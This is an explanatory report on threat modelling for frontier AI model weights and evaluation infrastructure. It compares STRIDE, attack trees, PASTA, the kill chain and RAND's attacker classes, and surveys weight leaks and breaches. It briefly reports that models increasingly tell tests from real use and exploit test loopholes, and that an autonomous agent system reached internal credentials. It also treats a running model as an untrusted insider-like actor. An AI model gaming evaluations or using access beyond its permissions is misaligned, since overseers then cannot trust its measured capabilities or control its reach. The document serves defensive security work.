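# Threat modelling of access to frontier AI model weights and evaluation infrastructure

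## Model weights, evaluations and threat modelling explained

Threat modelling means writing down what an organisation wants to protect, who might try to reach it, by which routes, and which assumptions the protection relies on. Software engineers have done it for decades. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, must do it for an unusual asset, a model's weights. These are a very large file of numbers that costs a great deal to produce and works equally well for anyone who has a copy and the means to run it. Developers must also model threats to the systems around that file, including the machines on which staff and outsiders test the model and the process for moving it from storage into public service.

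### From training to a query

A large language model takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next, using a series of layers. In its simplest form, a layer receives a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of numbers W, adds a second list b, and passes the result, Wx + b, through a further simple operation to the next layer. The numbers in W and b are the model's weights. (Engineers call the ones in b "biases", but people who discuss security usually count both as weights.) The weights start as random values. During training, software compares the model's predictions with real text, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. After enough repetitions, the weights encode everything the model can do. The model's architecture specifies how many layers there are, how large each table is, and in what order the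 operations run.

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes of storage, according to RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation whose study of weight security is a common starting point. For example, a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes.

Training lasts weeks or months, and hardware fails along the way, so the software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. A developer accumulates many checkpoints: half-trained versions, a version with its full abilities but no safety training, and the version that customers use. Anyone protecting the model has to keep track of all of them.

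Running a trained model is called inference. Most customers reach the model through an API, a programming interface that accepts a request and returns an answer. The customer's text goes to servers that the developer runs or rents. Software there splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words (three words make about four tokens). It feeds the tokens through the weights, picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The answer goes back to the customer, while the weights stay on the servers. Because every request passes through these servers, the developer can record requests, block dangerous ones or close an account.

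This arrangement requires many long-lived copies of the weights, with one ready for use on every group of machines that answers requests. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in graphics processor memory, points out that requests are handled on rented processors, in shared data centres and at distant sites, and that the same checkpoint serves millions of requests unchanged.

### Testing before and after release

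Developers learn what a model can do by testing it, because engineers don't write its abilities into it line by line. These tests, called evaluations, measure a model's abilities, how it behaves, and whether its safeguards hold when somebody tries to get round them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

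Evaluation results also affect security. Many developers have published frameworks that base a model's required precautions, including protection of its weights, on its measured capabilities. If a test misses a dangerous capability, the developer may protect the model too lightly.

Testing remains useful after a model's release because its abilities can grow beyond what the first tests measured. Much of the recent improvement in models comes from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, or from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The tests have also become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

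Evaluation infrastructure consists of the machines, test data, credentials, stored results and sandboxes used to test models. Sandboxes are isolated environments meant to confine what a tested model can reach. Some of this infrastructure belongs to third-party evaluators, which are organisations other than the developer that test its models. Evaluation infrastructure belongs in the threat model because it creates its own risks. Testers need access to the model, sometimes in a version without its usual safeguards. Test questions lose their value if they leak, since a model trained on the answers will score well regardless of its real ability. Stored results can also reveal a model's weak points.

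### The parts of a threat model

A small pharmacy that stocks morphine makes a good example. The morphine is an asset, something the owner wants to protect. The actors are the people who could get at it: the pharmacists, the cleaner, the delivery driver, a burglar, a customer with a forged prescription. Most of them have honest reasons to be in the building, but they still count as actors.

An access path is any route, authorised or not, by which someone can read, use or change the asset. The pharmacy's access paths include the shop counter, the delivery entrance, the key to the cabinet, and the often forgotten box of expired stock awaiting collection in the back room. A trust boundary is a point where something passes between parties who trust each other to different degrees. The counter is one, because the pharmacist there treats a piece of paper from a stranger as an instruction.

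A threat model also includes assumptions, such as the owner's belief that only two people have a key to the cabinet. If a former employee kept a third key, the cabinet is no longer protected, even though the lock is as strong as before.

Writing these parts down together lets the owner see what each precaution covers. For example, a heavier cabinet door won't stop someone with a forged prescription, and phoning the prescribing doctor won't stop someone with the third key. The owner can also spot an access path that has no precaution before anybody uses it.

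A frontier developer's threat model has the same parts but many more entries. The assets include the weights from every checkpoint, the evaluation results and the credentials that give access to other systems. The actors include researchers, technicians at a cloud provider, outside evaluators, criminals and foreign intelligence services. RAND sorts their very different capabilities into five classes. The trust boundaries include the API and the point where the developer's software runs on another company's machines. One assumption might be that this company keeps its customers' data separate.

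The comparison fails in one important respect. The next stocktaking will reveal that morphine has been stolen, but a similar check would not reveal that weights have been copied, because the original is still in place.

### Why RAND singled out the weights

RAND's study, by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, focuses on model weights and draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

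Model weights are valuable partly because producing them takes expensive computing power, data and research. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both announced in 2023. A rival with a copy of the weights could avoid those costs and pay only for inference, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, GPT-4's reported training bill would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. These prices are for an earlier generation of models, but the reasoning does not depend on the exact figures. *CloakLM* (2026) also argues that the trained model is the entire product for many providers, and that a competitor with a copy could offer it at negligible extra cost.

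The other, more practical reason is that weights are easier to guard than architectures or training data. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and many staff need to know it to do their jobs. Nobody can memorise terabytes of weights, and most people who work with a model do not need to read them directly, so the developer can give them an interface that returns results and resists copying. Training data are hard to guard because developers often collect them from public sources or buy them from commercial suppliers, and so never had exclusive control of them.

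The practical argument is weaker for models in heavy commercial use. RAND assumes that customers expect a model to be available online, and accepts that this limits how far a developer can isolate it. *CloakLM* describes a spread of serving machines that also makes isolation harder. RAND's study does not cover theft of source code and training data, tampering with a model, or misuse through a legitimate account, though RAND acknowledges that these matter. A developer that copied the study's scope into its own threat model would miss an intruder who alters evaluation results without touching the weights.

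### Holding a copy and using the model

Unlike an API customer, who can use a model without holding its weights, someone with a stolen copy may be unable to run it, for a while at least. According to RAND, they still need enough computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which might be possible to infer from the weights. The need for computing power rules out a person with an ordinary laptop but is unlikely to stop a government or a large company.

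Once the holder meets both, the developer can no longer control how the model is used. Filters that check questions and answers run on the developer's servers, so they are not included in a copy of the weights. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. These are copied too, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary could remove them and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. Bengio and colleagues note that stolen weights may already lack such protections, as they would if the copy came from a checkpoint saved before safety training. Losing an unreleased checkpoint can therefore be more dangerous than losing the finished model.

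A developer cannot take back a copy of its model's weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) discusses this problem for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. After the download, the developer can neither withdraw access nor monitor use. The same is true of stolen weights. A stolen API password is a lesser problem because the developer can cancel it the same day.

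How much danger a theft would add depends on what people can already download legally. The same paper cites an August 2025 comparison in which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge. On that one measure, a thief would have gained very little. Stealing a model well ahead of anything public would add more danger, so RAND's study excludes models whose weights are not critical to secure.

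### The public record of losses

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A year later, this still appears to be true of frontier developers, although one incident at a company that hosts other firms' models comes close.

In a theft, an outsider or a disloyal employee takes the weights without permission, whereas in a leak the weights spread beyond the people who were meant to have them, often through someone who received them legitimately. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak of his company's model and attributed it to an employee of a customer with early access. Mistral had given that customer a copy and was relying on the customer's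 staff to keep it private.

The near miss of 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October the company discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, reports that Fireworks' first notice found no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 9 November Fireworks revised that account, saying the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of customers (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). A second intrusion had followed on 24 October, when the security boundary that failed was that of an outside cloud provider hosting Fireworks' development machines.

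Fireworks replaced credentials, removed unnecessary privileges and isolated the affected systems. It also suspended customers' self-service dataset transfers for some kinds of work and moved some training jobs to a more isolated environment, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026).

Whether this counts as a theft of weights depends partly on the definition. 林 and 杨 both write that the intruders gained access to incomplete model weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes stolen "AI-specific data" and a financially motivated criminal group. According to 杨, the group wanted credentials to resell access to models, so the weights were probably not its target. None of the four reports mentions a finished model, and the unfinished ones belonged to customers of a hosting company. The finding about frontier developers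 therefore still holds, but after October 2026 it would be hard to maintain that intruders never reach model weights.

Other incidents can be mistaken for weight theft. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) covers Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies used networks of accounts to extract capabilities from its Claude model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it doesn't require a copy of the weights. The same entry records that Anthropic published 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, because of a packaging error. In May 2026, a compromised open-source library affected two OpenAI employees' devices and exposed some credentials. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of harm to its production systems or intellectual property, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue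 with open-source library* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion at the company, whose platform stores and distributes models. An autonomous AI agent system reached internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models.

The short list of confirmed losses is weak evidence that few have occurred. A developer may not notice that somebody has copied a file, or may notice and keep quiet. In 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum for OpenAI's employees and obtained internal secrets. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, who learned of the incident only when The New York Times reported it, according to GZERO Media's *oh btw openai got hacked and didnt tell us*.

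## Choosing a threat-modelling method

Depending on which published method it uses, a team starts with a diagram of its software, an attacker's goal, traces of past intrusions, or a list of the people it wants to keep out. The starting point affects which threats the team finds, so a developer that picks a method out of habit can miss whole groups of threats.

### Four questions

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, words them as follows:

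1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, developed this wording between 2006 and 2014 and thinks it is a mistake to rephrase it. "Working on" limits the analysis to what a team is changing now. If the question were "What are we building?", the team might feel obliged to analyse everything, including finished parts that are expensive to change. This limit suits software that changes every week, but a system for storing model weights may stay the same for months. Somebody has to schedule an examination of that system, because a developer that followed Shostack's advice to the letter might never examine it.

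The second question leaves out the word "threat" because technical staff can lose time arguing over what counts as one. The third leaves out the word "fix" because a team can also remove a risky feature, accept the risk, or transfer it to someone else. Shostack gives the example of a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents. The company would have to guard pictures it never uses again, so it may do better not to collect them. Similarly, a developer could delete old checkpoints that nobody needs instead of guarding them.

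The last question is the hardest to answer. A team can check that it drew a diagram, recorded threats and dealt with them. Over the years, it can also see whether penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) find fewer problems. None of this proves that the team thought of everything. In *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article, Hernan, Lambert, Shostack and colleagues admit that there is no well-established way to measure a threat model's quality. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, Shostack and fourteen other practitioners ask whether the job was "good enough". Shostack accepts that this wording helps beginners, but he prefers his own for the long term because "enough" is hard to define.

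OWASP, a software security non-profit, sorts techniques by which of these questions they answer. The questions come with no list of threats or attackers, so a team needs a method to identify them.

### STRIDE

STRIDE is Microsoft's list of six kinds of threat, whose initials spell the name. Each is the loss of a property a secure system should have. The definitions below follow Microsoft, and the pairing of threats with properties and system parts follows Hernan and colleagues.

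| Threat | Meaning | Property lost | Parts it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Using someone else's identity | Authentication | Processes, outside parties |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Integrity | Data flows, data stores, processes |
| Repudiation | Doing something and plausibly denying it | Non-repudiation | Processes, outside parties, stores that hold logs |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not have it | Confidentiality | Data flows, data stores, processes |
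| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable to its users | Availability | Data flows, data stores, processes |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that the system did not grant | Authorisation | Processes |

The input is a data flow diagram. It shows where data are kept (stores), the programs that handle data (processes), the movements between them (flows), and the people or systems outside. Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries. For each part of the diagram, the team records how each relevant threat could affect it. The output is a list of threats arranged by part, which engineers can turn into tasks.

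This only works if the diagram is right, and Hernan and colleagues offer some rules for checking it. Every data store needs somebody who writes to it and somebody who reads from it, and data must pass through a process to get from a person to a store. In their worked example, a sales database, the first diagram showed data going in but nobody reading them. The customer had never mentioned the readers, even though they mattered for security.

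STRIDE helps inexperienced teams consider threats they have not encountered before. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends it for that purpose but warns that it may miss important design flaws. A list of categories cannot replace thinking like an attacker, which the guide describes as both the most important and the most difficult part of the work.

Modelling a system in separate parts can also miss threats. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that parts which are safe separately may be unsafe together, often because joining them breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. For example, a system designed for a closed network faces new threats once somebody connects it to the internet. Shostack warns that analysts who fear missing such threats tend to study ever larger systems, and less and less of what they find is useful to the people doing the work.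 A frontier developer can reasonably let each team model its own part, provided that someone is responsible for the connections between them.

### Attack trees

With an attack tree, the team starts from an attacker's goal and works backwards. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a locked safe. "Open the safe" goes at the top. The next level contains ways of doing that, such as cutting the safe open or learning the combination, and the level after that contains ways of doing each of those. Branches can be alternatives (OR) or steps that are all necessary (AND).

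The team then gives each lowest branch a value, such as its cost to the attacker, and calculates upwards. If the branches below a point cost c₁, c₂ and so on, the point itself costs:

- min(c₁, c₂, …) if they are alternatives, because the attacker picks the cheapest
- c₁ + c₂ + … if all are necessary

In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, at $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay until a bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, which is the cost of threatening the person instead. The owner can see from the tree that a better defence against one attack helps only until another attack becomes the cheapest.

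The output is a ranking of attacks that the team can recalculate whenever a defence changes and filter by attacker. For example, an owner who worries only about bored graduate students can ignore the bribery branch, since those students are unlikely to try it.

An attack tree's results are only as good as its branches and numbers. Schneier suggests passing the tree to other people, possibly over several months, and accepts that they may still miss an attack. The numbers are a particular problem for state attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND study (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), points out that a state can reuse existing tools many times. Estimating the cost of an attack from scratch therefore overstates the cost to that state, and a tree built on such estimates would make the weights look safer than they are.

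### PASTA

PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, is a full programme of work in seven stages. The team:

1. defines the objectives
2. defines the technical scope
3. breaks the application into parts
4. analyses the threats
5. analyses weaknesses and vulnerabilities
6. models and simulates attacks
7. analyses the risks and decides how to manage them

PASTA appeared in 2015 as an alternative to Microsoft's method, according to *PASTA Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a university textbook chapter. Its objectives include business goals and legal duties as well as security. The output is a list of risks, with countermeasures proportionate to the value of what they protect.

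PASTA can incorporate other threat-modelling methods. VerSprite's *Understanding the 7 Stages of PASTA Threat Modeling* describes it as "connective tissue" between them, with attack trees used in the sixth stage and numerical risk models in the last. VerSprite sells PASTA services and so has an interest in promoting the method, but users also favour it. According to GitLab's *Threat Modeling*, the company compared several popular frameworks, found some too focused on coding, and adopted PASTA with minor changes.

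Starting with business objectives suits a company that would suffer most of the harm from its own failures. A frontier developer has to be more careful, because if a stolen model helped someone carry out an attack, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. An ordinary estimate of business losses would leave out that harm unless the team added it.

### The kill chain and the catalogues

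Lockheed Martin, an American defence contractor, developed the cyber kill chain to defend against well-funded intruders who pursue the same targets for years. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin objected that traditional incident response assumes an intrusion has already succeeded. They divided an intrusion into seven stages so that defenders could interrupt it earlier: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives.

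This method uses evidence from real intrusions. A member of the Lockheed Martin team, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, explains that each stage has its own indicators, which together identify a particular intrusion. A team that sorts its indicators and defences by stage can see where it would and would not notice an intruder.

The kill chain method is weaker against someone who appears to belong. In 2011 an intruder entered Lockheed Martin's network with valid credentials, and security staff at first took the intruder for a new colleague. They caught the intruder, but "we almost missed it," the company's director of cybersecurity told Dark Reading (*How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack*, 2013). An employee with permission to read the weights would not need most of the seven stages, and would leave few of the signs that defenders look for.

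Three public catalogues describe attacks rather than provide a threat-modelling method. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, which lists attackers' tactics (their goals at each point in an attack) and techniques (how they pursue them). MITRE also maintains ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which names and sorts attacks on learning systems, such as corrupting their training data, and the available defences.

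A team can search a catalogue of known attacks for entries that match its system or an incident report. The matches give it standard names, which help when exchanging information with other companies, and a list of attacks to check its defences against. Catalogues are less help in deciding which attackers matter or how much protection is enough. Their machine-learning entries also go out of date quickly. Nevo and colleagues worked from a March 2023 draft of NIST's taxonomy, and a developer starting now should use the current edition.

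### Starting from attackers or from access

Two more recent methods deal specifically with frontier AI. Nevo and colleagues first defined five classes of attacker, called operational capacities, according to an operation's money, people, time and existing access. They then listed, under nine headings, 38 attack vectors (distinct kinds of step that bring an attacker closer to the weights). Experts helped them rate how feasible each vector is for each class. They also described five levels of protection, one to withstand each class.

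The team kept an attack vector on the list only if it had some support, usually evidence that somebody had used it successfully in the real world. Without such evidence, either most of the experts who commented had to think the vector likely to emerge, or several experts had to testify to cases that were not public. A developer using the method judges which attackers it must stop, then gets a list of the kinds of attack they could probably carry out.

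Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, start from types of access. They ask what could go wrong when a developer lets an outside evaluator query a model, read its inner workings, change them, or use the machines around it. The input is the access an evaluation needs, and the output is a set of risks for each type of access, rated for severity in a matrix. They work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, and drew on 39 experts in a project that Google supported.

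This method covers accidents as well as attacks. One of its risk categories is access that stays open after the evaluator's work has finished, which can happen by accident and which a team that thinks only about attackers could easily miss. But the method covers only closed models and independent evaluators, so a developer would have to extend it to its own staff, its suppliers and government testers. Hurel and colleagues describe their mapping as illustrative and expect developers to tailor it to each evaluation.

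### Why RAND built its own structure

Nevo and colleagues drew on ATT&CK to organise their attack vectors, and on ATLAS for the vectors specific to AI. They adopted neither framework's structure because they wanted to study one problem, the theft of weights, in more depth and to write for policymakers as well as security specialists. They thought the frameworks' additional terms and structure would make the study harder for outsiders to follow.

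They treated the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risk, in much the same way. It had influenced many of the experts they interviewed, and the recommended protective measures resemble it in several respects. But they found that categories specific to AI, such as the security of weights in storage, made the recommendations clearer. An appendix matches their categories to NIST's for readers who already use the framework.

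These are good reasons for a study that has to explain a problem to governments. They matter less to a developer whose security team already records incidents under ATT&CK's names. That team would gain little from renaming everything. It could keep ATT&CK's names for daily work and use RAND's classes to decide how strong its defences must be.

Nevo and colleagues also had to choose between a flexible framework and a prescriptive one. General frameworks, including NIST's, have moved away from fixed security levels and now guide each organisation in setting its own requirements. This lets a hospital and a bank protect different things in different ways. However, two organisations can follow the same guidance and reach very different conclusions about what it takes to stop the same attacker. An organisation can also follow every instruction and remain insecure because the instructions are too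 vague.

Prescriptive frameworks list specific requirements. They work best for narrow classes of similar systems, such as industrial controls or cryptographic equipment. Their users know exactly what to do, but may focus on meeting the list and neglect a danger specific to their own organisation. The Threat Modeling Manifesto similarly values "a culture of finding and fixing design issues over checkbox compliance".

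The disagreement depends largely on who suffers when security fails. Nevo and colleagues think it reasonable, and perhaps beneficial, for organisations to set their own requirements when they are mainly responsible for their own economic well-being. They see a problem when a failure would affect society more widely, as the theft of a dangerous model could, because outsiders then need some way to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. RAND's levels are therefore closer to the prescriptive side, with suggested measures for each. They are still not a formal standard, and Nevo and colleagues want them to inform a security team's decisions, not replace the team's judgement.

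The case for shared security levels is stronger for frontier weights, because a developer that sets its own requirements also decides how much risk other people bear. But RAND's levels are best treated as a minimum, since its study covers only theft.

### Two ways of examining a store of weights

Suppose a developer keeps its finished models in one store. Training software writes to it, and the software that serves customers and the test machines read from it.

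A team using STRIDE would draw this arrangement and begin with the store itself. Four of the six categories apply:

- **Information disclosure.** Which processes can read the weights, and could any of them pass the weights to someone who should not have them?
- **Tampering.** Could somebody alter the weights, or swap the safety-trained version for another, without anyone noticing?
- **Denial of service.** Could somebody delete the only good copy, or fill the store so that training software cannot save to it?
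- **Repudiation.** Could somebody copy a file and plausibly deny it, and who is able to change the logs that would show otherwise?

Microsoft notes that elevation of privilege does not really apply to a store that just holds data, and that logs are the usual defence against repudiation. However, the team would consider all six STRIDE categories for each program that reads the store.

A team that starts from classes of attacker asks which of them could reach the store. The classes might include a lone professional with a few weeks to spend, a well-equipped criminal group, a senior researcher who already has access, and a state that can recruit staff and send people into the building. The team looks for the least capable attacker who would probably succeed, then compares that result with the attackers it had intended to stop.

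Both methods cover theft, but their answers differ on almost everything else. With STRIDE, the team considers sabotage and deletion, which RAND's study excludes. However, STRIDE does not show the team how much protection is enough, since a precaution that defeats an amateur and one that defeats a foreign intelligence service can both be listed as answers to "information disclosure". Attacker classes help the team decide how much is enough, but give it less help in finding which program or connection is weak.

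Insiders are easy to miss with STRIDE. Hernan and colleagues remind readers that attackers may have legitimate access to a database for their jobs, but this reminder is in the article's text, not in any of the six categories. A team could therefore mark the researchers' access as authorised and not examine it further. Nevo and colleagues put insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though they acknowledge that the measures only partly overlap. A developer that read the class as one kind of attacker might spend its whole budget on defending against outsiders.

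Most data flow diagrams omit physical access. Microsoft's six examples of trust boundaries, such as the one between a public and a private network, are all within or between computers. A data centre's door appears only if somebody thinks to draw it. RAND's list of attack vectors has a separate category for unauthorised physical access, with entries ranging from portable devices to an armed break-in.

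Neither method easily represents the model as an actor. A STRIDE diagram shows the stored model as data and the running model as a process, both of which are things to protect. RAND's classes measure attacks by the people and budget involved. Hurel and colleagues recognise model misbehaviour as a category of risk but set it aside to focus on human actions. Yet *AI Security Priorities* describes AI agents that have an insider's broad access and an outsider's ability to act at great scale, but no physical presence. It argues that traditional frameworks usually assume either many users with few powers or a few trusted people with many. To cover such agents, a team can draw the running model on the diagram a second time, as an outside party whose requests the rest of the system should not automatically trust.

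### Matching the method to the task

The Threat Modeling Manifesto warns against focusing too much on adversaries, assets or techniques, and recommends several representations of a system because no single view is ideal. A sensible minimum for a frontier developer is to use attacker classes to decide how strong the protection must be, and STRIDE to look for gaps in each system. The other methods are worth the effort when a particular task calls for them.

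| Task | Method | Grounds for choosing it | Signs of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the design of a new storage, testing or serving system | STRIDE | Works from diagrams that engineers already draw, and covers sabotage as well as theft | The list of threats keeps growing and nobody can rank it; no entry mentions staff or buildings |
| Deciding between defences for one asset | Attack tree | Shows whether a defence raises the cost of the cheapest attack | The team argues over invented numbers, or the tree has not changed since its first author finished it |
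| Running a company-wide programme tied to business and legal duties | PASTA | Connects technical findings to the value of what they affect | Months pass in the early stages without a single fix; harm to the public has no place in the estimates |
| Improving detection of outside intruders | Cyber kill chain | Shows the stages at which defenders would notice nothing | The main worry is an employee, who can skip most of the stages |
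| Describing incidents and checking coverage of known attacks | ATT&CK, ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy | Gives different teams and companies the same names | The team counts matched entries as a measure of safety |
| Deciding how strong the protection of weights must be | Attacker classes of Nevo and colleagues | Ties protection to a named opponent, which outsiders can also understand | The team can name its opponent but not the machines that hold copies of the weights |
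| Agreeing what an outside evaluator may use | Access types of Hurel and colleagues | Starts from what the evaluation needs, and includes accidents | The team applies it unchanged to employees, or to a model that acts on its own |

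## Listing who can reach the weights

A developer needs to know who can already reach the weights before it can decide which attackers to stop. A register of access lists every person, program and company that can reach an asset, what each can do with it, and why. The settings of the developer's login systems supply part of this list, but they won't show a cloud host's technicians or a forgotten backup, so somebody has to find the rest by asking around and searching.

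### What each entry records

At the second of its five security levels, RAND expects the security team to track which individuals, devices, services, roles and processes have access to what, and to remove permissions nobody needs any more. The list needs to include programs as well as people because whoever controls a program that can read the weights can use it to obtain them.

Each entry should distinguish four kinds of access. Someone who can read the weights can copy them. Someone who can use the model can send it text and receive answers. Someone who can change the weights can train them further or swap one version for another. An administrator controls the machine, for example by installing software or resetting accounts. Administrators may have no permission to read the weights, but they can often grant it to themselves, so an entry that said only "cannot read" would be misleading.

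The entry should also record which copy of the weights the access covers, why it is needed, who approved it, when it was last checked, and when it expires. RAND's third security level, which aims to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, allows nobody permanent access, so every permission needs an end date. A complete entry might record that an engineer administers the machines behind the public API because she is on call, that the head of infrastructure approved this in September, and that her access ends in December unless somebody renews it.

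### The five environments

RAND considers five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal deployment, deployment through a public API, and on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model independently. The table below lists who has which access in each environment for a typical developer that rents its machines. RAND does not set this out.

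| Environment | Can read the weights | Can only use the model | Can change the weights | Administers the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training software and the engineers who debug it | Staff who try out unfinished checkpoints | Anyone who can edit the training code, data or settings | Infrastructure staff and the cloud host |
| Research | Researchers whose tools load the full weights | Researchers who work through a restricted interface | Researchers who train the model further | Infrastructure staff and the cloud host |
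| Internal deployment | The software that runs the model, and its maintainers | Most employees, and AI agents working for them | Staff who install new versions | Infrastructure staff and the cloud host |
| Public API | The software that runs the model, and its maintainers | Customers | Staff who install new versions | Infrastructure staff and every company that hosts the service |
| On-premises | The receiving organisation | That organisation's ordinary users | The receiving organisation | The receiving organisation and its suppliers |

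In the training environment, people can change the weights without opening the file that contains them. For example, an engineer who edits the training code alters every later checkpoint. RAND therefore classes direct access to the weights, work on code that can access them, and work on settings that affect the system's security as "sensitive interactions". A register that listed only people with permission to open the file would omit most of those who could tamper with the model.

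The research environment is for work on large trained models, such as fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples). Researchers here have the best reasons to read the weights. In internal deployment, thousands of employees may use a model, but only a handful of people and programs need to read its weights. An AI agent that works there with an employee's permissions should have its own entry in the list.

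The public API has the most users, and nearly all of them can only use the model. Customers who fine-tune the model are a partial exception. They supply examples and get a modified version to use, but the developer's software makes the modification and the weights stay on the developer's servers. The register can record these customers as users who may request a change.

Access is hardest to record for on-premises deployments, because the developer no longer decides who has it. The developer cannot see the administrators, backups or suppliers of the organisation that holds the copy. The Mistral model that leaked was held by a recipient in this way. A developer that hands over a copy can at least require the recipient to keep its own access register and share it.

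### Researchers

Some research requires direct access to the weights. RAND points out that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives users full access to the weights. Such software does not meet the requirements of RAND's third security level, where even authorised staff have to work through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy.

RAND suggests three kinds of interface. One accepts only operations that the security team has examined. For example, a researcher could fine-tune a model by sending in data, receiving the output of the model's final layer, and sending back corrections, while the weights stay on the server. Another lets researchers run any code but limits how much data can leave the server. The most flexible lets researchers work freely on the weights within an isolated network, in a room that no electronic storage device may enter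 or leave.

The number of people with access matters as well as the interface they use. At the third level, RAND allows up to 100 people to run their own code with limited output, 50 to use the isolated network, and 20 to make copies of the weights.

Limits on output only work if somebody adds them up. One of RAND's examples keeps total output below 1% of the weights' size per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. Another gives each approved researcher one gigabyte a month, with a maximum of, say, 50 accounts. Together, those accounts would be allowed 50 × 12 = 600 gigabytes a year, 60 times the first limit. A developer that adopted both examples as written would have conflicting limits, which it could find by multiplying each quota by the number of people in the register who have it.

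The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a reduction unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND responds that better interfaces make the choice easier, since a researcher who can do the same work without reading the weights loses little. This is persuasive for fine-tuning but less so for research into a model's inner workings, which studies the weights themselves. Separating the four kinds of access in the register would at least show how many people's access is in dispute. For example, a developer with 400 names on its list may find that 350 of them only use the model.

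### Infrastructure and security staff

Infrastructure staff keep the machines running, and security staff decide who may log in to them. Both groups can affect the weights, though neither has a research reason to read them. RAND's third security level requires at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code, and it allows no way around this rule, such as a feature for forcing an urgent change. The register should therefore record who can approve changes and who can override approval.

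Emergency access is easy to overlook. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of protection, certain people, perhaps in operations, the legal department or law enforcement, may have "break glass" access to sensitive information, such as all the relevant encryption keys. This access particularly concerns RAND because it bypasses many of the usual defences and some of the people who hold it have little technical knowledge. A register compiled from lists of researchers and engineers would miss people in the legal department who have this access.

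Security measures can themselves add entries to the list. RAND's second level requires a qualified team, which may be external, to be available at all hours to respond to a breach. Its third level gives outside testers employee credentials and access to the system's design and code so that they can imitate an insider. Both measures are sensible, but each can give another company access to the developer's systems. The developer should end the testers' access when the test ends.

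Most people in the register will be honest, but RAND attributes a large part of insider risk to people without malicious intent who make mistakes or handle passwords carelessly. Removing an unnecessary permission reduces the risk of accidents too, and does not imply that its holder was under suspicion.

### Contractors

Contractors need individual entries. An entry for the contracting firm would not show how many of its employees hold a password, or whether one of them has moved to another client.

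In April 2026, unauthorised people used Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, through a contractor's access. The boundary that failed was the one around the contractor's permission to use the model. A contractor who can only send text to a model can generally pass on only that ability, whereas one who administers a server might pass on more. The kind of access listed for a contractor therefore gives a first estimate of what a developer could lose if somebody else took it over.

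### Cloud hosts

RAND expects a developer at its first security level to keep weights mainly with a standard cloud provider, whose guarded data centres are probably better protected than any a small company could build. The third level still allows a cloud provider but requires machines that no other organisation shares and a separate network for sensitive data.

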